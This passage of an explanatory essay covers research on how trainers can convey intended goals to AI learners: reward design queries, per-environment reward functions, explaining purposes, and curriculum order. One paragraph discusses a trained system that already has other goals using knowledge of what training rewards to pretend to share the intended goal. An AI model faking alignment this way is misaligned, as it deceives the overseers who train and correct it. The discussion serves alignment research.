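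Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers. In one experiment, as few as five random questions, each asking the designer to choose from a small set of reward functions, taught the learner more than a single choice among all 10,000. Selecting questions by how much they were likely to reveal worked substantially better than selecting them at random, and often let the learner recover the true reward function completely.

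Trainers can also write a separate reward function for each training environment instead of finding one that works everywhere. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested this in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, using an algorithm like inverse reward design to combine the functions. Across a grid task and a robot-arm task, writing separate functions took people 51 percent less time than writing a single one for all the environments, and the robot's losses in new environments were 70 percent lower. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. Participants were copying behaviour that the researchers showed them, so the study didn't test whether people can express their own goals this way.

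A trainer can also explain why a task is in the curriculum. The evidence that this helps is good when the explanation accompanies the task, as in inoculation prompting. It is weaker when the explanation comes beforehand, since Jose and Stastny's documents presenting exploits as harmless didn't prevent wider misbehaviour. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) found that agents learned the causal structure of their tasks better when they also had to predict explanations in words. Those explanations concerned how the tasks worked, so the finding only indirectly supports explaining a trainer's purpose.

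AI developers have begun to state their purposes at length. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have, and it plays a central part in training them. Researchers at Anthropic have also proposed an extra training stage in which a model reads documents about its intended principles, and the reasons for them, before it sees examples of good behaviour. They hypothesise that examples alone don't determine how the model should behave in new situations.

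Hubinger and colleagues suggest that programmers might want to limit what a system knows about exactly what training rewards, because a system that already has other goals could use this information to pretend to share the intended one. Wheaton's argument favors explaining the goal, because it relies on the system understanding it early. The two are compatible if trainers explain the goal before the system has any long-term goals of its own. But nobody can yet reliably check when a system develops such goals, and one that can read about its own training will probably find out what is rewarded anyway.

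Varying the order has the least evidence behind it. The rationale is that a random order can't carry an accidental message, but there seems to be no direct test of whether varying the order leads learners to the intended goal more often. Shuffling can also make learning harder, as it would have for the people sorting cartoon bugs, who did best when the exceptions came late.

Trainers who have a good reason for a particular order could therefore keep it and finish with a mix of tasks that resembles the learner's eventual job. In the bug experiment, a final block like this helped the networks that had seen the exceptions too early. A trainer who can do several runs could also use a different order in each one. If the resulting learners disagree about a new task more than learners trained in the same order do, at least one of them has probably learned something from its order that the trainer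 didn't intend.
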